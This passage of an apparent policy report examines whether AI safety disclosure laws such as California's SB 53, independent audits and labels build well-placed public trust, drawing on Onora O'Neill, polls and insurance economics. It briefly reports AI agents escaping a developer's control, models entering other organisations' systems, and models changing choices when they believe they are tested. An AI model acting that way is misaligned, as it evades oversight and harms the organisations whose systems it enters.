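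*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) names honesty, competence and reliability as the basic parts of trustworthiness. A developer can have one without the others, so a person could sensibly trust it to report its test results accurately but not to keep its agents under control. Critics of GPT-5.3-Codex's release questioned OpenAI's honesty about what its safety framework meant, while the escape of OpenAI's agents in July raised doubts about its competence. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was mainly a problem of reliability.

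General polls about trust don't distinguish between individual members of a group. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, while 18% said the same of journalists. Someone in the 90% might still distrust a particular doctor who had treated them badly. A question about "AI companies" similarly groups a developer that lets outsiders study its research with one that publishes as little as it can.

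O'Neill thinks the aim should be well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. She gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who defrauded investors of billions of dollars over almost two decades and would have caused greater losses if people had trusted him more.

Suppose half of all AI developers are careful and half are careless, and 50% of people trust each developer. The table shows two hypothetical changes.

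| | Trust in careful developers | Trust in careless developers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After companies publish informative audits | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| After a reassuring advertising campaign | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A poll that asked only about the industry as a whole would show that the audits lowered trust by 10 points and the advertisements raised it by 20. But the audits helped people tell the companies apart, while the advertisements persuaded more people to trust careless ones.

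Well-founded distrust can therefore be a sign that a disclosure law is working. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card because both were public. Readers who thought less of OpenAI after comparing the two documents were using them as the law intended, whether or not a court would agree with their conclusion.

Distrust can also be a mistake. O'Neill mentions parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it was more dangerous than the diseases. People could make a similar mistake about an AI company, and Brundage and colleagues note that favourable evidence from an audit could help clear a company that had behaved responsibly.

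Disclosure may also hurt the companies that are most open. Mascellino reports that, by the time of the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems. A developer that never looked for such cases would have had nothing to report and might have seemed safer. A rule that makes every developer look for problems and report them can reduce this unfairness. SB 53 does little of this, because its definition of an incident leaves out most events that hurt nobody.

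### Why more information may not produce more trust

O'Neill (2002) questioned the link between openness and trust in her BBC Reith Lectures. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she observed that British institutions were publishing more about themselves than ever, yet people told pollsters they trusted those institutions less. She argued that people place their trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and check it, and that large amounts of information they cannot check may only add to their uncertainty.

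She also thought publication could make people less honest, because those who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth" or write something bland. In the 2022 philosophy paper *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen takes up her argument that transparency and trust are in tension.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report may be an example. The public version was more definite than the private one about how far AI had sped up the company's research, as we would expect if O'Neill's argument is right, but nobody outside the company knows whether the prospect of publication caused the difference.

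O'Neill's historical evidence is weaker than her reasoning. Trust may have fallen in those years because of scandals or news coverage, and she doubted that it had fallen at all. She pointed out that people who claimed to distrust hospital consultants still wanted operations. By 2017 she was writing that polls showed little change in trust. If that is right, greater openness neither damaged trust in Britain nor noticeably increased it, which still counts against Newsom's claim.

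According to O'Neill's 2017 paper, people with little time or expertise may be unable to find, understand or assess published material. A system card is easy to find but harder to understand. For example, few readers will know how to interpret a figure for how often a model's belief that it was being tested affected its choices. Assessing that figure is harder still, because it requires access to the model.

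The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made it a little easier for readers to judge developers' risk assessments. It would have required developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce those assessments, so readers who could not repeat a test themselves would have known whether anyone else could. Legislators left this requirement out of the final law.

O'Neill argues that deception is the main threat to trust, while secrecy can be harmless, as when a doctor keeps a patient's records private. By this reasoning, SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk could do more for trust than all the documents it requires companies to publish. The ban's effect will depend on enforcement, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI over allegedly false assurances relies on older laws.

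### Trusting the people who check

Most people will have to rely on someone else to read the evidence, so they need a reason to trust that person. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits will increase trust only if people trust the auditors and companies that fail them face meaningful consequences. It adds that auditors need strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns.

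The American state laws only partly meet these conditions. Their fines are small, and California's law doesn't protect outside auditors who report a danger. Even in Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which may also matter to sceptical readers.

Brundage and colleagues cite polling that suggests Americans prefer assessments by independent experts to companies' assessments of themselves, and even to direct testing by the government. They link the demand for outside checks to growing scepticism about "safety-washing", in which a company exaggerates its safety work to improve its image.

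A committee appointed by politicians may therefore be less convincing than an expert group with no stake in the result. At the White House, President Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million. People who know about these donations could reasonably want proof that the members of Trump's committee are independent, although the donations do not show that it would be lenient.

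A simple label telling people that a model has passed an outside check could avoid some of the difficulty, but *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, suggests that such a label would be hard to design for everyone. Participants expected people to need different things from a label depending on how much they knew about AI, and some worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

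Interview participants most liked the idea of an unbiased outside authority issuing the labels. One thought the system should be centralised so that companies could not each invent their own. Interviews can show these preferences, but they cannot measure whether a label would change anyone's trust. The labels also mainly described how models perform, which is easier to summarise than whether a company is prepared for a catastrophe.

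Simple labels can mislead as well. O'Neill criticises school rankings that count exam passes as if all subjects were equally hard. Similarly, a B for an AI developer might combine good computer security with poor control of in-house models, and readers would not see the weakness. A more useful label would give the claim the auditor checked, the date and the result, and link to the full report for experts.

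### What opinion polls measure

In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times report on the poll does not give the number of respondents or the full wording of the questions. If there were about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be around three percentage points, and both figures would still be majorities.

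The first figure measures distrust imperfectly, because someone might think that a company is honest and trying hard but that nobody yet knows how to make AI safe. "Serious harm to society" could also mean a pandemic, mass unemployment or damage to children's mental health, and SB 53's disclosures mainly concern the first. The poll is therefore consistent with both Ball's view of what worries people and the view that they worry about catastrophes.

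Polls have found distrust of self-regulation too. Transformer reported in 2025 that most of Newsom's Democratic constituents did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves, but gave no figures. It also said SB 1047 had widespread public support across the political spectrum.

People often support a rule because they distrust the companies it covers, so polls showing support for AI rules do not prove that the rules create trust, though politicians may read them that way. Someone can want strict restaurant inspections and still avoid a local restaurant. If 80% of people supported compulsory AI audits both before and after a law required them, researchers could not tell from those two polls whether the audits had changed anyone's opinion of a developer.

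It would be more reliable to ask people how much they trust a named company before and after they see its audit than to ask them to predict their reaction. People may say an audit would reassure them because wanting one sounds sensible, and then ignore it when it appears.

People's actions are sometimes better evidence of trust than their statements. O'Neill notes that those who seriously distrust tap water can buy bottled water. By the same logic, someone who uses a chatbot every day presumably trusts it to some extent, though perhaps only for tasks like drafting an email. But O'Neill accepts that actions are poor evidence of trust when people have no choice, and nobody can opt out of the risk that someone else will use a chatbot to build a weapon. For catastrophic risk, researchers must therefore rely mostly on what people say.

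### Why trends since January 2026 cannot settle the question

A fall in trust between polls taken before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 would not show that the law had failed. Other events that year included the attack on Hugging Face, disputes over data centres and calls from AI executives for slower development. Any of these could have changed opinions far more than the safety documents that companies publish under the law.

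Comparing California with other states would not solve the problem, because developers publish their frameworks and system cards online, where people in any state can read them. Many companies had also published similar documents before the law required it, so little changed for their readers in January.

The effect would also be hard to detect because few people are likely to have heard of the law. If 10% of Americans knew about SB 53 and it raised their trust by 10 percentage points, trust in the whole population would rise by one point. With two polls of 1,000 people each, the margin of error for the change would be more than four points. A pollster would need about 39,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change.

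A randomised experiment could isolate the effect with far fewer people. Researchers could give everyone the same description of a developer and randomly vary one sentence about its safety checks:

- no mention of any check
- the company tested itself and passed
- an independent auditor passed the company
- an independent auditor found that the company had broken two promises

The average difference between the groups would show how much each message changed trust. About 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point difference reliably.

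The last message matters as much as the third. If trust rises when the auditor passes a company but does not fall when the auditor finds broken promises, people are responding to the mention of an auditor and ignoring the result. The researchers could also describe the auditor as strict to some people and lenient to others. If both descriptions raised trust equally, compulsory audits might give careless companies an easy way to look careful.

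Such an experiment would still overstate the effect of a real audit, because participants have to read about the audit, while most people outside a survey would see only a headline or nothing at all. Any gain in trust might also fade after the next incident, so researchers would need to question the same people again some months later.

Disclosure may change whom people rely on only if it is easy to use. Diners seem to have responded to restaurant hygiene grades, which they could read from the pavement, but heart patients, who had less time and less choice, seem not to have responded to hospital ratings. Reports on AI companies are probably closer to the hospital ratings, since they are hard to interpret.

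### Customers, insurers and investors

Businesses that buy AI, insure it or invest in it can evaluate a developer more easily than the public can, because they can pay experts to read an audit and can ask the developer for unpublished documents. According to *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), audits help customers and investors check a company's claims about itself, and a successful audit increases investors' confidence.

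Even expert buyers need this help. The same paper cites a catalogue of 43 questionable research practices that fall short of misconduct but still misrepresent what AI systems can do. Benchmark results that look professional could mislead a bank choosing a model. An auditor can examine how the developer got those results without revealing its trade secrets to the bank's other suppliers.

A customer can also make an audit a condition of buying. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to give their report only to the company they audited, but a hospital can still demand a copy before it signs a contract. The report has to describe any gaps in the auditor's access, so the hospital can ask about them.

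Because insurers have to put a price on risk, they could reward good audits more precisely than anyone else. In the earlier example, a pass from a strict auditor cut the chance that a company was in breach from 20% to 5%, while a pass from a lenient one cut it only to about 17%. Suppose an insurer expects to pay out $50 million a year for a developer in breach and $10 million for one that complies. Its expected cost is $18 million without an audit, $12 million after a strict auditor's pass, and about $17 million after a lenient auditor's pass.

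An insurer that knows which auditor is strict can therefore offer a discount of up to $6 million for the strict audit and only about $1 million for the lenient one, which gives developers a reason to choose a strict auditor. People who see only the word "passed" cannot tell the two audits apart, so their trust gives developers no such incentive.

Expert readers of developers' reports, such as insurers, shareholders and business customers, care mainly about their own losses. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. Shareholders can lose their investment but usually do not have to pay for harm beyond that, and they may profit if a company takes risks to release a model sooner. Business customers also have little reason to check for harm to strangers.

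The confidence of business customers and investors is useful evidence that a product works and a company is well run, but weaker evidence that the public is safe from a catastrophe. O'Neill warns against treating the two audiences separately, with "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". A developer could avoid this by publishing a short, plain summary of the same audit it shows its insurer, including the auditor's criticisms and what the company has done about them.
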